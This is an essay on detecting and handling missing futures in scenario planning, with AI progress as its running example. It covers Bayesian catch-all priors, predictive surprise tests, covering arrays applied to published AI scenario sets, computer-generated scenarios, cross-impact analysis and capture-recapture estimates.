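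*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that an open-minded Bayesian may never settle on correct predictions if people keep adding new hypotheses forever, even after somebody has proposed the true one. If people eventually stop adding hypotheses, the Bayesian will end up making correct predictions once the true one has been proposed.

In one example, a coin is fair and the fair-coin hypothesis has already been proposed. Every so often, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that all the tosses so far were bound to come out exactly as they did and that the next one is biased. These new hypotheses get smaller and smaller priors, because their priors come from the probability left in the catch-all. But each toss halves the likelihood of the fair-coin hypothesis, while a hypothesis written afterwards to fit every toss has a likelihood of 1. If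 enough tosses pass before the next hypothesis is proposed, its perfect fit outweighs its tiny prior, and the Bayesian makes another bad prediction.

Their solution is to give a new scenario a limited prior and treat it as having predicted past data exactly as well as the existing list did, so that old evidence counts neither for nor against it. Only new data can then make it more probable than the others.

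If the planner applied this rule to C, it would start at about 16%, with B at 74% and A at 10%. Another round of the same readings would put C at about 65% and B at 34%. Waiting the extra quarter would be a modest delay, and it would help protect her against a scenario she might have tailored to the numbers.

The rule is too strict if someone described the scenario before the readings came in. The UK government's 2023 set included a scenario with very capable AI and limited use, so a planner who rediscovers it in 2029 could fairly give it credit for readings from the years in between. If she instead wrote a scenario last week to explain a puzzling survey, she should wait for the next survey before giving it credit.

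### The surprise test

The planner can notice that her listed futures are predicting badly without giving the catch-all a likelihood. Under future B, her four readings had a probability of about 0.05, while the readings most typical of B (low uptake three times and flat capability once) have a probability of 0.46. Her readings are fairly unusual if B is true and even more unusual if A is true.

She can't judge this from a low probability alone. After ten rounds, even the sequence most typical of B has a probability of only about 0.0004, because so many sequences are possible. A comment on the *G.A. Barnard* post makes the general point that if a low likelihood were enough to reject a hypothesis, rejection would be far too easy.

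Statisticians therefore use predictive checks, which compare the data with what a hypothesis would normally produce. A planner could do this as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a summary, such as how many capability readings are rising.
2. For each listed future, work out how often the summary would be at least as extreme as the one observed.
3. If every listed future fails at least one check, suspect that the list is incomplete.

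The table gives the results for the planner's indicators.

| Observation | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| All three uptake readings low in one round | 0.8% | 51% |
| Capability rising in one round | 90% | 10% |
| All six uptake readings low in two rounds | 0.006% | 26% |
| Capability rising in both of two rounds | 81% | 1% |

A fails on uptake in the first round, unless the three surveys all reflect the same fact, in which case the chance is 20%. B looks doubtful after one round and fails on capability after two.

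The result depends heavily on which summary the planner uses. If she instead adds up the probabilities of all complete sequences that are no more likely under B than the one she saw, the total is 19% after one round and still 9% after two. The total stays this high because B's good predictions of uptake offset its poor predictions of capability, so it is better to check each kind of indicator separately.

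The test will also raise false alarms. Suppose B is true, the uptake readings have already ruled out A, and the planner checks capability every quarter. If she sounds the alarm whenever capability reads "rising", she has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. If she waits for two rising readings in a row, the chance falls to about 6%. If C were true instead, she would still catch it within a year about 97% of the time, so waiting for the second reading is worth it.

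Most planners have no numerical likelihoods, but they can look for a simpler sign that a scenario is missing: different groups of indicators keep favouring different scenarios. In the example, uptake favours A when most of its three readings are high and B when most are low, while capability favours A when rising and B when flat. The two groups disagree in about 18% of rounds if A or B is true, and in about 82% if C is true. Disagreement in at least three rounds out of four would happen only 2% of the time if the list were complete, but 84% of the time if C were true.

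The planner using the UK government's five scenarios saw one such disagreement and concluded that her evidence was mixed. That conclusion would be fair after one disagreement, but not after three in a row.

An alarm can come from a faulty indicator as well as from a missing future. In the food inspector's case, the fault was in the test strips. Capability scores could rise during a real slowdown if companies trained their models to do well on the tests. If scores rose in 30% of readings under B instead of 10%, two rising readings in a row would have a 9% chance and wouldn't be very surprising. The planner should therefore check her indicators before she rewrites her scenarios.

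If a surprise test raises no alarm, that doesn't mean the list is complete, because the test can't detect an omitted scenario that would produce the same readings as a listed one. In October 2002, a surprise test would not have flagged Iraq's secretive disarmament, because active weapons programmes explained the evidence just as well. Similarly, a planner who tracks only public AI models would get no alarm if companies withheld their best ones.

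### How large should the catch-all be?

The planner gave her catch-all 20% without saying why. She could have justified a number by how often past scenario sets left out what happened. Philosophers of science often point out that scientists have repeatedly replaced successful theories with ones nobody had thought of, and some conclude that today's best theories deserve a low probability. If a planner looked at 20 old scenario sets and found that six had left out what happened, she might reasonably start a new catch-all at 30%.

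Nobody can yet compile such a record for AI scenarios that run to 2030. The cases described earlier can't substitute for one, since they were chosen because their scenario sets were missing something. A record also lowers confidence in every scenario set by the same amount, however carefully each set was built.

In *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, Jellema (2022) looks for more specific reasons to suspect a missing explanation. He writes about criminal trials, where scholars have suggested that a conviction should require a 90%, 95% or even 99% probability of guilt. A judge who always reserved 20% for innocent explanations nobody had thought of could never convict anyone. Jellema would therefore let courts treat the stories before them as complete unless there is good reason to suspect that a plausible one is missing. For example, the police may have investigated only one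 suspect, or both sides' accounts may contain gaps that make no sense.

The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff has similarly argued that, in science, a field's own poor record gives more reason to doubt it than the failures of science as a whole do.

When there is good reason for suspicion, Jellema doesn't try to put a number on it. He thinks the court can still say that one story is better than another, but shouldn't treat guilt as proven. Similarly, the planner can still say that B explains the readings better than A, but not that B is probable.

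Specific reasons to think a scenario list is incomplete seem more useful than a general record of past omissions, because they distinguish careful lists from careless ones and often suggest what to add. The UK government's 2026 set provides two such reasons, the gap in its capability and adoption scores and the warning it includes about that gap. A record of omissions can still help the planner choose a starting probability.

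Conflicting indicators are another specific reason to enlarge the catch-all, but she must count them only once. If she enlarges it because her readings conflict, and then uses the same readings to update it, she will overstate the evidence that her set is missing a future.

### A monitor whose probabilities add up to 100%

The German appliedAI Institute publishes a live monitor of AI progress for European decision-makers. As of 6 August 2026, its *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) gave these probabilities for the next 36 months.

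| Projection | Probability | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | Improves only marginally | Existing AI spreads |
| Continued Pace | 50% | Improves steadily | Uneven but accelerating |
| Accelerated Pace | 45% | Gains compound, with possible sudden jumps | Organisations are forced to adapt faster than they can |

The probabilities add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for a catch-all. The Institute calls the projections "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" and says one of them "will most closely describe what actually happens". This is almost certainly true, because something on a list is always closest. But a planner could easily read "45%" as the chance that the Accelerated Pace projection is accurate, when it is only the chance that it will be closer than the other two.

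For capability alone, this does little harm, since the three projections cover nearly every speed of progress, as the OECD's four classes do. The Institute says that the projections differ only in the speed of technical progress, and that adoption follows from it. But each projection also includes its own account of adoption, jobs and public finances, and these accounts don't cover every possibility. None describes AI improving very quickly while most organisations carry on much as before.

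If that happened, the monitor could correctly raise Accelerated Pace to 90%, and readers would then expect the labour market to transform within two or three years, as that projection describes. The probabilities can't show that a projection fits on capability but not on adoption. The Institute's experts, who review the monitor's AI-assisted assessments, could add a note saying so or write a new projection.

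The missing future matters most for the Institute's policy advice. The Institute considers 20 of its 33 recommended measures worth taking under any of the three projections, so most of the advice doesn't depend on which one is closest. But it recommends five only for Accelerated Pace and labels them "45%". These include emergency taxes and plans for mass job losses, and the need for both depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as how capable it is. If only half of the futures with accelerating capability also had rapid adoption, the chance of needing those two measures because of Accelerated Pace would be about 23%.

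The opposite error is also possible. The Institute says that AI's impact could keep growing after its capability plateaus, because existing systems could still transform a good deal of office work. Some of the measures reserved for Accelerated Pace might therefore be needed even if AI barely improves.

The Institute could fix most of this by reporting adoption separately from capability and saying when the two point to different projections. A fourth line for "none of these" would be harder to fill in, and a reader who saw "10%" there wouldn't know what to prepare for.

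## Searching for missing futures before choosing indicators

A planner should look for missing futures before she collects any data, because she will choose signposts that distinguish between the futures already on her list. If she thinks of future C only after three years of uptake surveys, she may have no data on the indicator that would have revealed it.

A scenario planner can search for missing futures by checking which pairs of outcomes her scenarios contain, having a computer generate futures, comparing lists from separate teams, or reversing an assumption that all her scenarios share.

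### Counting pairs of outcomes

Suppose each factor in a scenario set has two outcomes, such as high or low capability. Any two factors can then combine in four ways. Pair coverage is the share of these combinations, counted across all pairs of factors, that appear in at least one scenario.

Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, define a strength-2 covering array as a table in which, for any two columns, each possible pair of symbols appears in at least one row. For a planner, each row is a scenario and each column is a factor.

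Katona, and separately Kleitman and Spencer, worked out in 1973 how many two-valued factors a given number of rows can cover. In the form used in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011), the limit for *m* scenarios, where *m* is more than 4, is

maximum number of factors = C(*m* − 1, ⌊*m*/2⌋ − 1)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and ⌊*m*/2⌋ is half of *m*, rounded down. Five scenarios can cover C(4, 1) = 4 factors, and six can cover C(5, 2) = 10.

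*Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) describes a way to build the largest possible table. For five scenarios, it gives this:

| Scenario | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | High | High |
| 3 | High | Low | High | High |
| 4 | High | High | Low | High |
| 5 | High | High | High | Low |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. A fifth factor won't fit. Each factor's rarer outcome must occur in at least two scenarios, because it has to appear with both outcomes of every other factor. It can occur in at most two of the five scenarios, so it occurs in exactly two. The rarer outcomes of any two factors must occur together in one scenario, but they can't share both of their scenarios, because each must also occur without the other. So each factor needs its own pair of scenarios,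 and every two pairs must overlap. Among five scenarios there are at most four such pairs, for example scenario 1 paired with each of the others.

The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios using five factors in 2023 and another five using six factors in 2026, so both sets were bound to have gaps. If a reader sorts every score into high or low, each pair of factors has four possible combinations, which makes 40 for five factors and 60 for six. Five scenarios must miss at least two of the 40, or at least three of the 60. But the Office could still choose which ones to miss, and six scenarios could have covered all 60.

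### Auditing the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a larger set of five main scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a rogue AI system frightens governments into cooperating. In Arms Race, the United States and China run secret state projects. In Take-off, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent.

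The Centre for Future Generations explains its method in unusual detail. It began with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't. Nine factors make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, for a total of 144. Five scenarios can't cover all 144, but six could, so any gaps in the Centre's ten endings come from its own choices.

One of the nine factors is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off all seem to reach that point, while the stories of Plateau and Big AI never report it. A future without automated research therefore has to be one of those four endings. There are 16 ways to combine "no automated research" with an outcome of another factor. On a reading of the stories, 12 of them appear and these four don't:

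| Missing combination: no automated AI research, and... | Could both be true? |
|---|---|
| The US and China each launch a huge state project to win an AI race | Yes. Governments can race towards something they only expect |
| At least 20 countries, including the US and China, agree on binding limits to AI development | Yes. The agreement could be the reason nobody automated AI research |
| Researchers find a reliable way to align AI that is too advanced for people to check | Yes, though they would struggle to test it |
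| One developer is at least a year ahead of all its rivals | Yes. It might have better data or more chips |

All four missing futures are coherent. The agreement is probably the most important omission, because one of its purposes might be to prevent automated research. If it worked, a planner in 2029 might see that AI research hadn't sped up much. Using the Centre's list, she could attribute this to a shortage of data and money, as in Plateau, or to companies concentrating on products, as in Big AI. She wouldn't find deliberate restraint on the list, and might not realise that progress could restart quickly if the agreement collapsed.

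The Centre explicitly ruled out an arms race without rapid gains from automated research, arguing that AI would probably not become such a high security priority without those gains. But in its own Arms Race story, both governments start their projects in 2026, after an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and AI agents don't dramatically speed up the American project until late 2027. The story therefore seems to include about a year of the combination that the Centre called unrealistic.

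Another exclusion conflicts with the Centre's definitions. The Centre assumed that, without an international agreement, there couldn't be both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China. It defines a "clear front-runner" as one at least a year ahead of its competitors, and calls the American lead "narrow" if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions are met if the clear front-runner is Chinese, because the best American developer is then behind. The assumption therefore removed a coherent future that an American or European government would want to consider, in which China has a clear lead.

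The Centre also left out powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. This is reasonable for a stress test. As a list of hypotheses, though, it turns the release of a powerful open-weight model into a signpost for disaster, because the filtered list has no future in which the release goes well. (One Plateau ending, A Bright Winter, comes close, but its open models are mostly older or smaller ones.)

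Some gaps in a set of scenarios should stay empty. For example, no ending has AI agents that triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a six-step office task. It's hard to imagine how both could be true, so a planner loses little by leaving that combination out.

Pair coverage also can't reveal a factor that was left off the list. The Centre considered rapid uptake, defined as more than a billion people using AI weekly, but dropped it as "downstream", mainly because it thought use depended on capability, competition and safety. A set could therefore cover all 144 combinations of the Centre's factors and still have no scenario in which AI is capable but not widely used.

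Scenarios that cover every pair of factors can still miss combinations of three. Four scenarios are enough to cover every pair among three factors, but they include only four of the eight possible worlds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by including all eight combinations of three factors for each of four kinds of threat, which takes 32 scenarios. Covering every combination of the Centre's nine factors would take 512.

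### Having a computer generate futures

A computer can examine far more combinations than a workshop. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, present a program that works roughly like this:

1. An analyst lists the actors, what they want, and the events that can happen. Each event has conditions and effects. For example, a country has to mass its forces before it can attack.
2. A script works out the starting situation from data for a chosen date.
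3. The analyst picks the outcomes that distinguish one future from another, such as which countries are at war, and sets a budget, which is the largest number of events a story may contain.
4. The program searches the possible sequences of events, rejects any that break its rules, and returns one story for each outcome it can reach.

The rules require actors to have a reason for what they do and events to connect with one another. The program doesn't rank futures by likelihood, so a strange one has the same chance of appearing as a familiar one.

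Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the program as if it were 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events, and compared its stories with what happened over the next five years. They used six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Of the 15 possible pairs, the program found stories of war for five. Three of those five fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

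Five pairs chosen at random from the 15 would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. Five chosen at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time, so the result is much less striking than it first looks. The back-test also used a definition of war broad enough to include the exchange of strikes between Iran and the United States on 22–24 June 2025.

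The stories can be odd. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia. A planner who only wants to know which wars are possible can ignore this detail, but one who takes signposts from the story will watch for Ukrainian appeals to Iran.

The failure was clearer in the shipping test, which was about how a disruption at the Suez Canal might affect a European manufacturer that relies on parts from Asia.

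| Canal closed | Ships diverted | Factory stops | In the generated set? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Didn't happen |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Tesla, Volvo Cars and others stopped production in January 2024 |

The program missed the production stops because a factory in the model stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts, which takes more than five events. Allowing six or seven events didn't add any outcomes. The model counts every late delivery as one event, however long the delay, so a shortage that develops gradually uses up the allowed events. Slow diffusion of AI could be hard to generate for the same reason, since it consists of many small decisions and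 no dramatic event.

Hindsight probably helped the program in both tests. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried to limit this by setting the thresholds for relations between countries from 2020 data and taking the shipping events from sources written before 2021. Because they used the *Ever Given* blockage to set some shipping thresholds, they didn't count that outcome as a success. But they chose the countries and shipping routes knowing what had happened. One of the four routes was the port of Baltimore, which closed in March 2024 after a ship hit a bridge. Few people would have chosen it alongside the Suez Canal in January 2021. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the back-tests as illustrations, which seems right. They could run a fairer test by publishing possible outcomes for 2031 now, on a topic that somebody else picks.

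Whatever the budget, the program can't use an event that the analyst left out. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The model had no railway, so it could generate a diversion but not one by rail. If an analyst modeling AI leaves out the event of a hospital buying a system and then hardly using it, the program can't generate that story.

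Another rule could remove futures with capability but no uptake, even if the model is good. The program keeps a story only if something the analyst cares about ends up different from how it started. If a labour ministry cares only about employment, the program will reject a future in which AI becomes very capable and employment stays the same. The analyst can switch this rule off, and should if she plans to use the results to interpret indicators.

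### Cross-impact balances

An older method, cross-impact balance analysis, looks for combinations of outcomes that fit together and doesn't need a sequence of events. Analysts judge how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another. A computer then checks every combination and keeps those in which the combined influences support every outcome in the combination.

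An example with invented scores shows how this works:

| Influence | On rising capability | On flat capability | On high uptake | On low uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising capability | | | +2 | −2 |
| Low uptake | −1 | +1 | | |
| Strict liability laws | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Patient investors | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two rows, the method rejects rising capability with low uptake, because rising capability gives high uptake a score of +2 and low uptake −2. Adding strict liability laws changes these scores to −1 for high uptake and +1 for low. The method still rejects the combination, because low uptake gives flat capability a score of +1 and rising capability −1. Adding patient investors changes those scores to −1 for flat capability and +1 for rising, so the method accepts the combination.

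This is an advantage over the UK government's method, which deletes pairs one at a time. A pair that looks implausible alone may make sense once other factors are present, but pairwise deletion removes it permanently.

In the Suez case, cross-impact analysis would have considered the combination of factory stops and diverted ships, because three yes-or-no outcomes make only eight combinations. It would have kept or rejected that combination based on the analysts' scores, which are the method's main weakness. If everyone involved believes that capable AI spreads quickly, and nobody thinks of liability laws or patient investors, the computer will reject a future in which AI is capable but not adopted, and the analysts' assumption will look like a calculated result.

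### Comparing independent lists

A planner can also estimate how many futures she is missing without knowing what they are. The technique, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. She later catches a second batch and counts how many are marked.

Suppose one team of planners names 12 futures and another names ten, with six in common. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its ten futures are about half the total, there are about 20:

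estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams have named 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different futures, which suggests that both have missed about four.

Software engineers use the same idea when several people inspect a program separately. If the reviewers mostly find the same faults, few probably remain, but if their lists barely overlap, there may be many more. Engineers can later check this estimate of remaining faults against the faults users report, but planners have no similar check on futures that never happen.

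The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every future is equally easy to think of. If both teams have read the same reports, the estimate will usually be too low. Suppose there are 36 futures, and the six that both teams listed all came from one famous report. One team thought of six more and the other thought of four more, with no overlap. The formula still gives a total of 20 futures, with four missing, when in fact neither team found 20 of the 36.

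AI scenario writers do not work independently. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, and Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios. Its staff also met regularly with other scenario writers to share ideas and criticise each other's work. This probably improved the scenarios, but it makes agreement between these scenario sets weak evidence that they cover everything.

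A planner could ask people from different fields, such as hospital managers and AI researchers, to list possible futures before they talk to each other. She could also ask where each idea came from, and leave out any that both groups took from the same source when she estimates the total. However, very different groups can make the total look too large because their lists overlap so little, as when economists list only economic futures and engineers list only technical ones.

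The estimate is also sensitive to what counts as the same future. One team might write "AI progress stalls" and the other "AI companies run out of data". If the planner counts one more pair of entries as a match, the overlap rises to seven and the estimated number of missing futures falls from four to about two. If she counts one fewer, the estimate rises to seven missing futures. She can reasonably use the method to decide whether to keep looking, but shouldn't use it to set the probability of a catch-all hypothesis, because four obscure missing futures could together be less likely than one familiar future on the list.

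### Reversing what every scenario assumes

The remaining method is to write down what is true in every scenario, reverse one of those statements, and ask how the result could come about. Shell's work in the early 1970s is a famous example of questioning an assumption in this way. Most people expected oil to keep flowing, but Shell's planners included a future in which producing countries restricted supply. When some of those countries imposed an embargo in 1973, the company's leaders had already thought through something similar. (This is one celebrated success, and nobody celebrates the reversed assumptions that led nowhere.)

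The Centre for Future Generations openly states one assumption that its scenarios share. Its overview, *The future of AI*, calls futures without disruption unlikely and then says "there is no business-as-usual scenario". The headline of its press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*, makes a stronger claim. The Centre argues that even existing AI could change work and culture if people adopted it widely. That may be true, but it depends on the adoption happening.

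Reversing the assumption gives a future in which AI keeps improving but ordinary life changes little by 2030. This could happen, for example, if AI diffuses as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Two of the Centre's endings resemble parts of this future. In A Bright Winter, AI becomes an ordinary tool, but only after its progress has stalled. In Unstable Pause, AI companies make rapid progress while the United States and China restrict the release of their best models. Very capable AI therefore gets limited use, but because of a ban that governments could lift in a day. They could not end limited use that way if slow organisations were the cause. A planner with only the Centre's version would watch treaties and release rules, and might miss evidence from hospitals that already have access to good AI.

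Reversing an assumption works less well when its opposite is vague. "AI does not disrupt society" covers weak AI, unused AI, and useful AI that people adapt to easily. As with "anything other than A", the planner can't predict anything definite from it until she chooses one of these. She also has to notice an assumption before she can reverse it, which is hardest when everyone in the room shares it. An outsider who keeps asking why can help her notice it.

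### When a future deserves a place

These methods can easily produce more futures than anyone can use. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for at most ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming readers. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to judge how useful 65 government capabilities, such as shutting down a dangerous system, would be in each of their 32 scenarios, which would take 2,080 sets of judgements. They rated only 13 of the capabilities and say they ran out of working hours.

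Adding futures can also distort the list drawn from them. Of 15 emergency scenarios that the American disaster agency FEMA used for planning, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say this tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. A planner who adds five variations on rapid AI progress could create the same problem.

A workable rule is to add a future if it would change a decision or the reading of an indicator. The planner can test this by giving the candidate future a small prior. In the example with futures A and B, her four readings made B 88% likely. If she adds C with a prior of 1%, the same readings make B about 76% likely. If she would cut a programme only when she was at least 80% sure of B, adding C changes her decision, so it belongs on the list.

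A missing future is worth listing if it would change either a decision or how a planner reads the evidence. In 2002, the possibility that Iraq had disarmed secretly predicted almost the same evidence as active weapons programmes, but it called for a very different decision. The possibility that a benchmark has reached its ceiling may not call for any new policy, but listing it stops a planner from treating flat scores as evidence that AI has stalled.

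If a candidate future would change neither the evidence an analyst expects to see nor the plans she would make, she can merge it with a future already on the list. For instance, AI progress might stall because of a shortage of chips or data. A health department would probably see the same test scores and make the same plans either way, so it needs only one entry. An industry ministry deciding whether to subsidise chip factories needs two, because its decision may depend on which shortage caused the stall.
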